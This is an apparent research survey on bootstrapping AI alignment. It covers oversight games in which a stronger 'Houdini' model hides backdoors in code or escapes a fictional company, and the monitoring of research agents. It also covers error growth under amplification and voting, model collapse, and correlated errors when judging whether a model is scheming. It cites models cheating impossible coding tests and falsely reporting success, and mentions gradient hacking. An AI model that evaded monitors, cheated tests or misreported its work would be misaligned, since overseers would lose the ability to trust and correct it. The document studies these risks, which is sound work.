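Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, built a mathematical model of bootstrapping. They treat each step as a game in which a weaker, trusted AI, the Guard, tries to stop a stronger AI, the Houdini, from evading oversight. They had language models play four such games:

- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard inspects the code.
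- In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers and the Guard picks one.
- In Mafia, five Guards try to work out which of the other players is the Houdini.
- In Wargames, the Houdini tries to escape from a fictional AI company while the Guard tries to prevent it.

Each model received one Elo rating for its play as a Guard, *G*, and another for its play as a Houdini, *H*. The chance that the Guard wins is

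*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the two ratings are equal, and about a 9% chance when Houdini is rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues then chain the games together. When the Guard wins, the model it was overseeing becomes the Guard for the next, stronger Houdini. The whole process fails if any Guard loses, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances of winning at each step.

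How many steps should a developer take? Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, and each point of general capability adds one point to a model's rating in both roles. Let *b* be the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of equal capability, which depends on how easy cheating is to detect. With *n* equal steps,

chance that every step succeeds = [1 / (1 + 10^((800/*n* − *b*)/400))]ⁿ.

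| Number of steps | Capability gap at each step | Success if *b* = 0 | Success if *b* = 400 | Success if *b* = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 100 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |
| 16 | 50 | under 0.001% | 13% | 81% |

In the middle case, *b* = 400, four steps leave each Houdini 200 points more capable than its Guard, but the Guard's advantage more than makes up for this. The Guard wins each game 76% of the time and all four 33% of the time. With 16 steps, it wins each game 88% of the time but all 16 only 13% of the time. Even against a Houdini of equal capability, the Guard would lose one game in eleven. Beyond a certain point, smaller steps hardly improve each check and mostly add chances to fail.

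The number of steps matters less here than the Guard's advantage. Doubling the advantage from 400 to 800 points raises the success rate for four steps from 33% to 88%, more than any change in the number of steps could. If the Guard has no advantage, extra steps only lower the success rate.

Engels and colleagues estimated the success rate in each of their four games at a total gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for that game.

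| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The rates fall further as the gap grows. In every game except Backdoor Code, greater capability helped models more as Guards than as Houdinis, so additional steps are more worthwhile over large gaps. In Backdoor Code the Houdinis gained more, but only because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, not because they hid them better.

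These figures rest on some pessimistic assumptions, including that every new model is an enemy, even if it barely differs from a trusted predecessor. A developer might reasonably expect a minor update to be less risky than a completely new model, in which case many small steps would look better than they do in the table.

Other assumptions are optimistic. The calculation assumes that a Houdini that loses becomes a fully trusted Guard, but catching a model's backdoor does not make the model trustworthy. It also treats the steps as independent, though Engels and colleagues note that errors at one step may affect the next. The models cheated only because their prompts told them to, and no people took part in the oversight. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how likely a real handover is to succeed.

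### How much research companies already delegate

AI agents already do a large part of the research that produces their successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

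OpenAI warns that part of the increase may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), the company also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its latest models came from. For GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with the coding agent Codex. Those working on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named. So the agents contributed least to ideas in the areas closest to alignment.

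This may change soon. One of the researchers had no confidence that people would stay ahead in generating ideas for much longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. Such a system could also work on alignment while people set the priorities.

Anthropic measures delegation differently, by tracking how much of its research and development AI performs (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, 2026). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area. The estimate comes from internal records such as Slack messages,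 and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to rate AI's work.

Anthropic also relies on AI for most of the checking. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them. These figures don't measure how much misbehaviour the monitors missed.

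The checks also have to keep up with faster development. A METR study of Anthropic, summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems. If testing a new model takes as long as before, each generation is now about twice as big a step. In the example with a 400-point advantage, going from four steps to two lowers the chance of success from 33% to 25%.

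The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports Anthropic's warning that if a step fails unnoticed, rare cases of misalignment could compound once AI systems build their own successors. These cases could become more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control.

### Would companies use their AI for alignment?

Critics of bootstrapping doubt that companies would seriously try it. AI companies already employ many people capable of alignment research, but most of their researchers work on capabilities, and critics see no reason to expect companies to assign human-level AI systems differently. A company might answer that today's models are not dangerous enough to justify a change, and that it will shift its priorities when models become dangerous enough. But its closest competitor will probably be only a few months behind at that point, so the company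 will face the same competitive pressure to delay the shift as it does now.

One reply is that alignment may not need most of the labour. If a company always spends 5% of its research effort on alignment, and AI makes all research ten times as productive, alignment research speeds up tenfold too. It might even speed up more than capabilities research, if the latter is more limited by computing power.

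The reply depends on AI being about as useful for alignment as for capabilities. If AI made capabilities research ten times as productive but alignment research only four times as productive, alignment would fall behind by a factor of 2.5, even if its share of the effort stayed the same. OpenAI's finding about where ideas come from suggests that such a difference is possible. Leike raised a related problem in 2022. Much of the daily work in alignment is ordinary machine-learning research, so an assistant built for alignment could speed up AI progress even more. He expected other research to be automated anyway, in which case building the assistant would not change the overall pace.

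Recent figures give the critics some support. During one week in July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing power for safety. The share was higher, about 12%, for research that AI carried out, which suggests that the company doesn't reserve its AI labour for capabilities. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power.

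At OpenAI, the time researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Growth picked up after an incident in July involving the AI platform Hugging Face. This shows that a company can shift its priorities quickly after a visible failure. But for bootstrapping, the shift would have to come before such a failure, because people might not be able to correct a misaligned successor.

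Some people at these companies also want development to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes companies will do so voluntarily and has called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a verifiable pause, so that alignment research can catch up. If competitors slowed down too, a company could move more of its AI labour to alignment without losing its lead.

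## How random errors grow over rounds and how voting can reduce them

Repeated retraining, like bootstrapping, requires each new model to be at least as trustworthy as the last. In iterated amplification, a bad answer from any copy in the group can spoil the result that the next model learns. If failures occur at random, one can calculate how fast they grow.

### How a 1% failure rate becomes 63%

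Suppose a person answers a question with the help of *m* model calls. Each call fails with probability ε, independently of the others, and any failure spoils the final answer. The failure rate of the whole group is then

ε′ = 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ,

which is roughly *m*ε as long as *m*ε is small. With ten calls and a failure rate of 1%, the group fails 9.6% of the time. If the next model learns to imitate the group perfectly, failures included, it starts the second round at 9.6%, and a group of its copies fails 63% of the time. After a third round, only about one answer in 23,000 is good.

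The failure rate grows this fast because each round multiplies the number of calls behind an answer by *m*. After *n* rounds the failure rate is 1 − (1 − ε)^(*m*ⁿ). With ten calls per answer in each round, an answer after five rounds depends on 100,000 answers from the original model. For the final failure rate to be 1%, the original model could fail only about once in ten million calls.

The person can slow this growth by noticing bad subanswers and asking again. If the person catches a share *c* of them, the failure rate grows by a factor of about *m*(1 − *c*) per round, so with ten calls they would have to catch 90% to keep the rate steady. Using fewer subquestions also helps. In the 2018 experiments, the permutation task needed only two subanswers per question, and accuracy fell only slightly with each level of recursion.

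When Christiano raised this problem in 2016, he imagined a failure worse than an occasional slip, in which a model behaves like a good assistant nearly all the time but like an adversary with probability ε. If one of ten assistants preparing an experiment plan is an adversary, it could write its subanswer to mislead the person who combines the subanswers, so it is reasonable to assume that one failure spoils the whole plan.

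### Three copies and a vote

His remedy is reliability amplification, which combines several copies of a model so that the group fails less often than one copy. Three copies discuss a question, and each proposes an answer. Each copy then approves every proposal it finds acceptable. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and ties are broken at random.

In the ideal case, two good copies always outvote a bad one. The group then fails only if at least two copies fail, which has probability

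3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

Lyons and Vanderkulk derived an equivalent formula in 1962 for computers that run three copies of a component and take the majority result. They assumed that the copies fail independently and that the circuit counting the votes never fails. Under these assumptions, voting reduces a failure rate of 1% to about 0.03%.

Now combine the two steps. Three copies vote on each of ten subquestions, and the person uses the ten winning answers. The failure rate after one round is

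ε′ = 1 − (1 − 3ε² + 2ε³)¹⁰ ≈ 30ε².

This is smaller than ε only if ε starts below about 3.5%.

| Starting failure rate | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, without voting | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1%, with voting | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.0002% |
| 3%, with voting | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 4%, with voting | 4.6% | 5.9% | 9.7% |

A model that fails 3% of the time therefore improves from round to round, while one that fails 4% of the time gets worse, slowly at first and then fast. Using five copies instead of three would raise the threshold to about 11% but require 50 calls per question instead of 30.

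### When the copies fail together

Copies of a model share the same weights, so some of their failures will coincide. Suppose a fifth of failures affect all three copies at once and the rest remain independent. Voting then leaves a failure rate of about

0.2ε + 3(0.8ε)² = 0.2ε + 1.92ε²,

and ten subquestions turn this into roughly 2ε + 19ε². The failure rate at least doubles each round despite the vote, going from 1% to 2.2%, then 5.1%, then 14%. More copies would shrink only the second term. For errors to die out with ten subquestions, shared failures must make up less than a tenth of the total, whatever the number of copies.

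Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that shared failures remain a fifth of the total. After the first vote, about nine in ten of the remaining failures are shared, since the vote has removed most of the others. If the next model learns these mistakes and all its copies repeat them, the second vote corrects almost none of them, and the failure rate rises from 2.2% to about 18%.

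Voting would work better if the voters were less alike. Clymer hopes that a varied group of AIs would go wrong in different ways or, in effect, that they would share only a small part of their error.

### What the vote needs from the copies

The ideal formula assumes that the good copies recognise a bad proposal. Suppose they can't, and the choice between proposals is random. Exactly one of three copies is bad with probability about 3ε, and a random choice then picks the bad proposal a third of the time, so the failure rate is about ε, the same as for a single copy.

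More generally, let *d* be the chance that the bad proposal wins in this situation. For small ε, the failure rate after one vote is about 3*d*ε per subquestion, or about 30*d*ε for a question with ten subquestions. Failures therefore grow each round unless *d* is below about 3%. If the bad proposal wins one time in ten, failures triple each round. At that rate, holding a second vote among the winners of three separate votes would just about stop the growth, but it takes nine copies per subquestion.

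Good proposals are easy to recognise in arithmetic, where the good copies all arrive at the same number. In Christiano's example of how recognition can fail, there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. If copies with different good answers can't agree that both are good, no vote can push the failure rate below 1%. Experiment plans are closer to this example than to arithmetic. The safety researchers who scored research proposals in *TASTE* agreed with one another about as often as chance would predict, and copies that judged plans no better than these researchers would gain little from voting. But rejecting a sabotaged plan may be easier than ranking two honest ones.

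Plans also involve more than one decision. Suppose three copies each have a different experiment in mind, and the group votes for the first step of one experiment. The other two copies may not know how to continue it, so if the copy that proposed it fails later, neither can take over. Christiano says the copies must develop a shared plan that any of them could carry on.

He also requires the copies to be roughly equal in ability. A much more capable adversary could steer the other two towards whichever of their own proposals has a flaw too subtle for them to notice. This is a reason to vote among copies of one model, even though copies are more likely to fail in the same way.

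Finally, discussion takes time that each copy could have spent on the question itself, so reliability amplification makes the group less capable. Amplification does the reverse, making the system more capable and less reliable. Suppose a vote divides the failure rate by *R* and costs Δ points of ability, while a round of amplification multiplies the failure rate by *R*′ and adds Δ′ points. Alternating the two can improve both ability and reliability if

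Δ′ / log *R*′ > Δ / log *R*.

For example, suppose each round of amplification adds 5 points and multiplies failures by ten, while each vote cuts failures to a third but loses 1 point. About two votes would reverse the increase in failures from one round, leaving a gain of 3 points. If each vote cut failures by only 10%, it would take 22 votes and lose 22 points. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but far from certain, that some procedure meets the condition.

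### Questions on which a model nearly always fails

How much a majority vote among three copies of a model helps depends on how the model's errors are spread across questions. If the model has a 1% chance of failing on every question, and the copies fail independently, the vote lowers the failure rate to 0.03%. The average failure rate is also 1% if the model always fails on one question in a hundred and never on the rest, but then the vote changes nothing. Voting can also increase errors. On a question that the model gets wrong 80% of the time, three copies that fail independently give the wrong answer 90% of the time.

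Christiano treats this as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. He wants to make such questions harder to find, because someone who wants to mislead the model will look for them. His example is a model that fails whenever it reads a particular phrase. He proposed splitting the input so that no copy reads more than a small piece of it, and having the copies vary their wording at random. An attacker would then have to get the copies to produce the phrase themselves. An argument that wrongly persuades every copy is harder to guard against, since at some point a copy has to judge whether one step follows from another. Christiano later added that this way of splitting the input can't work on its own.

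### Does training remove random errors by itself?

The calculations so far assume that the new model inherits the group's failure rate, but it may do better. Suppose the group answers a particular question correctly 90% of the time and otherwise gives scattered wrong answers. A model that learns these frequencies exactly still fails 10% of the time if it samples from them, but it is right every time if it always gives its most probable answer. This works for short answers, but a 1,000-word plan has no single most probable version.

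Reinforcement learning might have a similar effect. If the overseer misjudges an answer at random 1% of the time, the answer's average reward changes by only about 0.01, too little to make a terrible answer attractive. Christiano noted this in 2016, and he later funded a project by Richard Möhn to find out whether iterated amplification needs explicit reliability amplification. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes Möhn's plan to adapt the code from the 2018 experiments to reinforcement learning, make the overseer fail on purpose and measure how the overall failure rate changed.

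Möhn ran trials only with a tiny model on easy tasks. Mistakes in the set-up made some of the results useless, and others merely confirmed how the code worked. In one encouraging result, the trained model became more reliable than the amplified system it was learning from. Möhn left alignment research in 2020, before running the reinforcement learning experiments.

A recent study of mathematics training, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), gives much better evidence on the same point. It compared how a model's weights would change after training on correct rewards with how they would change if some of the rewards were wrong. One version flipped rewards at random, and another flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. The table shows how well the direction of the change in each version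 matched the direction under correct rewards, where 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and −1 the opposite. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors made the step smaller without changing its direction. If each reward flips with probability ε, the average step is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so 20% random errors leave 60% of the original step. Errors that followed a rule pushed the model the same way on every question, and at 30% they more than cancelled out the correct rewards.

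Random errors cancel because each training update combines many questions. Wilson and colleagues found that a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that question. So a wrong reward on one question does little harm unless wrong rewards on other questions push the model in the same direction.

The errors didn't cancel completely. Over nine training steps with majority-vote rewards, the total error grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.59. Unrelated errors would have given an exponent of about 0.54 over nine steps, and 0.5 in the long run. The difference between 0.59 and 0.54 is small but probably real. This result does not show how errors would build up over thousands of steps.

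These results concern errors in rewards, which add up from step to step. In the amplification calculation, errors multiply because every answer depends on many others. Training that averages out random errors would reduce this effect, but it wouldn't help with an error that all the copies make.

### Using the vote as a training signal

Majority-vote training, which rewards a model for giving its own most common answer, is the closest thing to a large-scale test of voting in a training loop. It resembles reliability amplification but has no discussion step.

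If a question has only two possible answers, repeatedly applying the voting formula, 3ε² − 2ε³, should push any failure rate below 50% towards 0% and any rate above 50% towards 100%. For example, a failure rate of 40% on a question would fall to 35%, then 28%, then 20%, while a rate of 60% would rise to 65%, then 72%, then 80%.

The second pattern occurs in practice. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model that trained on competition problems far too hard for it, so the most common answer was nearly always wrong. Over training, almost all of its answers came to agree, and its accuracy fell to zero. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. This would be a serious weakness in an alignment assistant, since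 people most need help with hard questions.

The formula treats each question separately, but a model can also learn from one question how to answer another. Wilson and colleagues looked at 66 hard problems, not used in training, for which the model's majority answer was initially wrong. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would have changed. Training on correct answers still did better, raising majority accuracy on a standard test of 500 problems from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training on votes.

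Majority-vote training becomes riskier the longer it runs. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports that, on about 17,000 problems, it at first improved a model as quickly as training on correct answers did. After 400 to 600 steps, the model's test accuracy peaked and then collapsed, while its reward for agreeing with itself suddenly rose. On a set of 12,000 easier problems, accuracy collapsed after the model had gone through the set more than twice. A small set of problems with known answers was enough to tell when to stop training.

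Repeated questions may be part of the cause. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when a model is trained repeatedly on the same questions, and they recommend new and varied ones. This advice would be hard to follow when training an alignment assistant. In the experiment-plan study, getting 100,000 graded outputs from about 300 proposals would require more than 300 plans for each proposal.

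The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* lists several safeguards, such as ignoring votes with too little agreement or intervening when correct answers start to disappear, but notes that the reward still comes from the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* instead gives verified answers more weight in the vote, which adds information from outside the model but requires a way to verify them.

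### Retraining on unfiltered output

A model that trains on its own output without selection can also get worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The models first lose rare content and eventually produce text that barely resembles the original data.

Rare content can disappear by chance. Suppose one plan in 300 uses an unusual but valuable kind of control condition, and the next model trains on 300 sampled plans. The chance that none of them contains this control is (1 − 1/300)³⁰⁰, or about 37%. If every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, the control has about a 73% chance of disappearing by the fifth round, and once it is gone it cannot return.

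Shumailov and colleagues retrained a small language model on text from its predecessor and found that its predictions of real text got worse. When they mixed in 10% of the original data each time, the damage was minor. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) then showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that language models got worse from round to round if each new dataset replaced the last, but not if the new data was added to all the earlier data, including the original set.

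Their mathematical model, a sequence of linear regressions, explains the difference. If new data replace the old, each round adds the same amount of error, so the total after *n* rounds is proportional to *n*. If data accumulate, round *i* adds an amount proportional to 1/*i*², because the new data are a shrinking part of the whole. The total then never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the error from the first round. The original data in their language experiments were stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the anchor need not come from people, as long as it comes from outside the loop.

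More recent experiments also show that unfiltered loops can do damage, but not always. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) compared models trained on their own text with models that kept training on real text. By the fifth generation, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 2.13 times as high for a model with 160 million parameters and 1.46 times as high for one with 2 billion. But in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), the variety of a model's output stayed the same for five rounds, as long as the samples followed the model's own probabilities exactly and the model trained on each only once. On average, such samples match what the model already predicts, so training on them doesn't push it in any particular direction. The repeated training in that study changed the models' confidence far more than their knowledge. Both results may hold,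 since a model's output can stay equally varied while its predictions of real text slowly worsen.

The form of the training data also affects whether performance declines over rounds. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a model repeatedly trained on its own notes about short passages and then answered questions about the passages. When its notes were rewrites of the passages, they got shorter over the rounds and its answers got worse. When it instead listed what the passages implied, the notes got longer and its performance didn't decline. One proposed remedy is to keep the original passage in the training data.

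Unlike all these loops, expert iteration and iterated amplification try to improve the answers before training on them, so model collapse is poor evidence that they must fail. They can still lose rare content, because both methods train on a limited number of samples. Developers can apply the same remedy by keeping researchers' own plans in the training data of every round. In iterated amplification, the person's continuing examples of how to split questions partly serve the same purpose, though the answers still come mostly from the model.

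### Adding a check to the loop

A check helps only as far as it separates good answers from bad ones. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) retrained four programming models for five rounds on 5,000 of their own programs per round. It compared accepting every program, accepting those that passed a fixed check, and letting the model choose by its own scores. The fixed checks tested whether a program compiled, or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on a standard programming test, and shows the best fixed check and the best form of self-review for each.

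| Model | Before retraining | No review | Fixed check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model got much worse under every policy. Song and colleagues conclude that stable retraining needs verification from outside the model. The table only partly supports this, since self-review did better than the fixed check in three of the four cases. On a second test, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no review.

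Other measurements are less favourable to self-review. In the last round for Qwen2.5-Coder, 90% of the programs that passed the compile check ran successfully, compared with 32% of those the model chose itself and 33% without any review. In the clearest failure, the model's scores for its own programs rose while the programs got worse. Song and colleagues prove that once a reviewer gives the same score to everything the model is likely to write, its review has no effect.

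None of the checks tested whether a program solved its problem. A program can compile and still do the wrong thing, much as an experiment plan can have all the required sections and still lack an adequate control. The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about loops that check only the form of an answer. It provides little evidence about expert iteration with a good checker, which improved mathematical ability over several rounds in the work by Singh and colleagues.

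Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a check that does carry information about the right answer. They trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images. The images degraded badly without a verifier. When a verifier removed poor images, the generator's final digits looked about as good as those from one trained on all 60,000 real images.

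They also analysed the process mathematically for linear regression, where a verifier with its own estimate of the true relationship accepts only data points close to that estimate. If the verifier is slightly wrong, the model converges to the verifier's estimate instead of the truth. Suppose the true slope is 2.0 and the verifier's estimate is 2.1. A model that starts at 2.5 improves until it reaches 2.1, while one that starts at 2.05 gets worse because it also moves to 2.1. Making the verifier stricter changes how fast the model converges, but it still converges to 2.1.

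Similarly, a researcher acting as the verifier could remove many of the assistant's random mistakes in the first few rounds, but later rounds could pull the assistant towards the researcher's own mistaken ideas.

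## Systematic errors that reviewers do not notice

Reviewers can remove only the mistakes they recognise. Adding reviewers helps if they miss different mistakes, but it does nothing about an error that looks right to all of them.

Suppose a batch of research contains 100 errors. For 90 of them, each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching the error. The other 10 follow from something that everyone in the field believes, so nobody catches them.

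| Independent reviews | Ordinary errors left | Errors that nobody can see | Share of remaining errors that nobody can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 18 | 10 | 36% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 10 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 10 | 93% |

Three reviews remove almost 90% of the errors, but further reviews would find almost none of the rest. The next model then trains on these remaining errors as approved work. Voting among copies of a model has the same weakness, because the copies share many of their failures.

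### Small biases that reinforce themselves

An early critic of iterated amplification argued on a forum that hidden errors would ruin it even if voting worked as intended and the people involved made no mistakes. An error that no copy of the model detects survives the vote and passes into the thousands of copies in the next group, where it affects different answers in different ways. The next model then learns all of these variations.

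Such errors can arise without anyone doing anything wrong. For example, a researcher might reject an experiment plan because she remembers a similar one that failed. The model is given only the plan and the rejection, so it may learn the wrong reason, such as that the sample was too small. The critic expected every round to add distortions like this. Voting would keep each model close to the previous one, but nothing would keep it close to what people originally wanted. The critic compared this gradual drift to a random walk with extremely small steps.

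How far a model drifts depends on whether its steps are related. After 100 steps in unrelated directions, it would typically be about ten steps from where it started, compared with 100 if every step went in the same direction. In iterated amplification, the person also keeps supplying new examples, which should correct any drift they can see. The argument is therefore much stronger for errors that push the model the same way every round.

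Quintin Pope, summarising work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, describes how a bias could grow from one model to the next. A model with a slight bias against some group of people prepares its successor's training data, partly by removing texts that seem factually implausible. It removes too many favourable texts about the group. The successor learns from what is left, becomes more biased, and filters the data for the model after it.

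Suppose the collection starts with equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable texts, and each model discards one in ten of the remaining favourable texts. After five rounds there are 59 favourable texts for every 100 unfavourable ones. This assumes that the bias stays constant, whereas Pope expects it to grow. He thinks the same could happen with factual beliefs, political attitudes and writing style. An alignment assistant that slightly overrated one method of detecting deception might discard papers reporting that the method had failed, because it judged them to be badly done.

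Mixing older data into every round prevented much of the damage in experiments on unfiltered output. It protects less if the model also chooses which older data to keep, because its earlier choices then influence later ones. Pope and his collaborators were also working on a way to find changes that nobody had thought to test for. They would collect texts from the old and the new model, group them by content and have another model label the groups. If 90% of the texts in a group labelled "positive statements about geese" came from the new model, training had probably made the model more favourable to geese. This could reveal a lot of drift, but not a bias that the labelling model shares.

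### What automated research has to deliver

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply this concern to bootstrapping. They worry that people could fail to align the next model and be confident that they had succeeded. They assume that the AI agents doing the research are not scheming, and they set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next model, because people would then know they had failed.

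In their account, all the research on aligning the next model feeds into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that that model is scheming. The assessment could be a formal safety case, a risk report or just one person's judgement. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the model.

A low estimate of the chance that a model is scheming is useful only if it is calibrated. Among models that assessors give a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred should turn out to be schemers. If the new model will do alignment research too, the assessors must also estimate whether people can judge its research well enough to assess its successor.

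Early on, agents run the experiments and people decide what the results imply. Later, the agents propose new concepts and measures and write more of the assessment, while people act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

### Errors in a single study

Researchers cannot safely test how a very capable model would behave if it had the chance to do serious harm, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internals and experiments on weaker models with deliberately planted flaws. If people systematically misjudge what the results imply, agents trained on their ratings will make the same mistake, and reviewers will approve it.

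Current models already make many mistakes on hard tasks, and they sometimes pass off bad work as good. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These failures are easy to catch because the testers know that the tasks are impossible, so they are not examples of the undetected errors that the argument is about.

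A flaw does more harm if it is in a measure that other studies use. People devised the "performance gap recovered" measure, which agents then tried to maximise. If an agent devises the next such measure and nobody notices a flaw in it, the flaw will affect every study that optimises for that measure.

### Ten studies and one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong when every study in it is sound, if the studies share a mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all assume the same theory of why models behave as they do.

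Suppose the odds that a model is scheming start even, and each study is a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. Each pass then halves the odds. After ten independent passes, the odds are 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%.

Now suppose all ten tests rest on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, every model passes every test and the results show nothing. Imagine 2,000 models, half of them scheming:

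- All 1,000 honest models pass.
- The assumption holds for 900 of the schemers, and about one of these passes all ten tests.
- The assumption fails for the other 100 schemers, and all of them pass.

Of the 1,101 models that pass, 101 are scheming, or about 9%. With *n* studies, the general formula is

P(scheming) = (0.9/2ⁿ + 0.1) / (1 + 0.9/2ⁿ + 0.1).

A perfect set of results is evidence that something is wrong with the tests. Sound tests would have caught nearly all the schemers, while worthless tests let everyone through, so the ten results raise the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 18%. The answer is therefore higher than the 5% you would get by halving the original 10% chance that the studies are worthless.

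| Number of studies | All independent | All on one assumption | Half on each of two unrelated assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 23% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 14% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

After the first ten studies, more of the same kind barely reduce the risk of error. Splitting ten studies between two unrelated assumptions reduces it far more than adding 90 studies that share one assumption, and so does checking the shared assumption itself. If researchers could reduce the chance that this assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the same ten studies would leave a risk of about 1%.

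In practice, assessors have to find shared assumptions themselves. Some are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same tool, but comparing studies two at a time can miss others. For example, three studies could each be wrong half the time, with the third wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Any two of them would look independent, yet all three would be wrong together a quarter of the time, twice as often as if they were independent.

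The dependencies can also change suddenly. Many studies may assume that a model can't do gradient hacking, which means deliberately choosing its behavior during training to control how training changes it. If the next model can do this, all of those studies fail at the same time.

A reader of the forum summary by Bowkis and colleagues compares this to the pricing of mortgage-based investments before 2008. Analysts used data from a period when house prices had only risen to estimate how likely loans were to default together. Each model looked correct until prices fell. The reader doubts that better ways of combining the evidence would have helped, because nobody involved had a reason to question how the problem had been set up.

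Assessors could rely on a few key studies to keep the dependencies simple. But if an agent picks the studies, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement about which ones matter.

### Why an AI's errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers also share assumptions and make mistakes that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect more trouble from AI research.

Training on human approval selects for whatever people approve, including errors they don't see. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, one of the four researchers behind the paper, compares this to training a Go program only to beat one weak opponent. The program learns moves that work against that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. Human researchers also want their reviewers' approval, but they don't go through thousands of rounds of training to get it.

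AI errors may also be unlike human ones. Reviewers know where to look for human mistakes, partly because they have made similar ones. They are less likely to consider that a model might recognise an AI-written test by its style, although models can identify authorship from very subtle clues. Some future arguments may rest on concepts that people can't understand, and even a careful reviewer could not find errors in those arguments.

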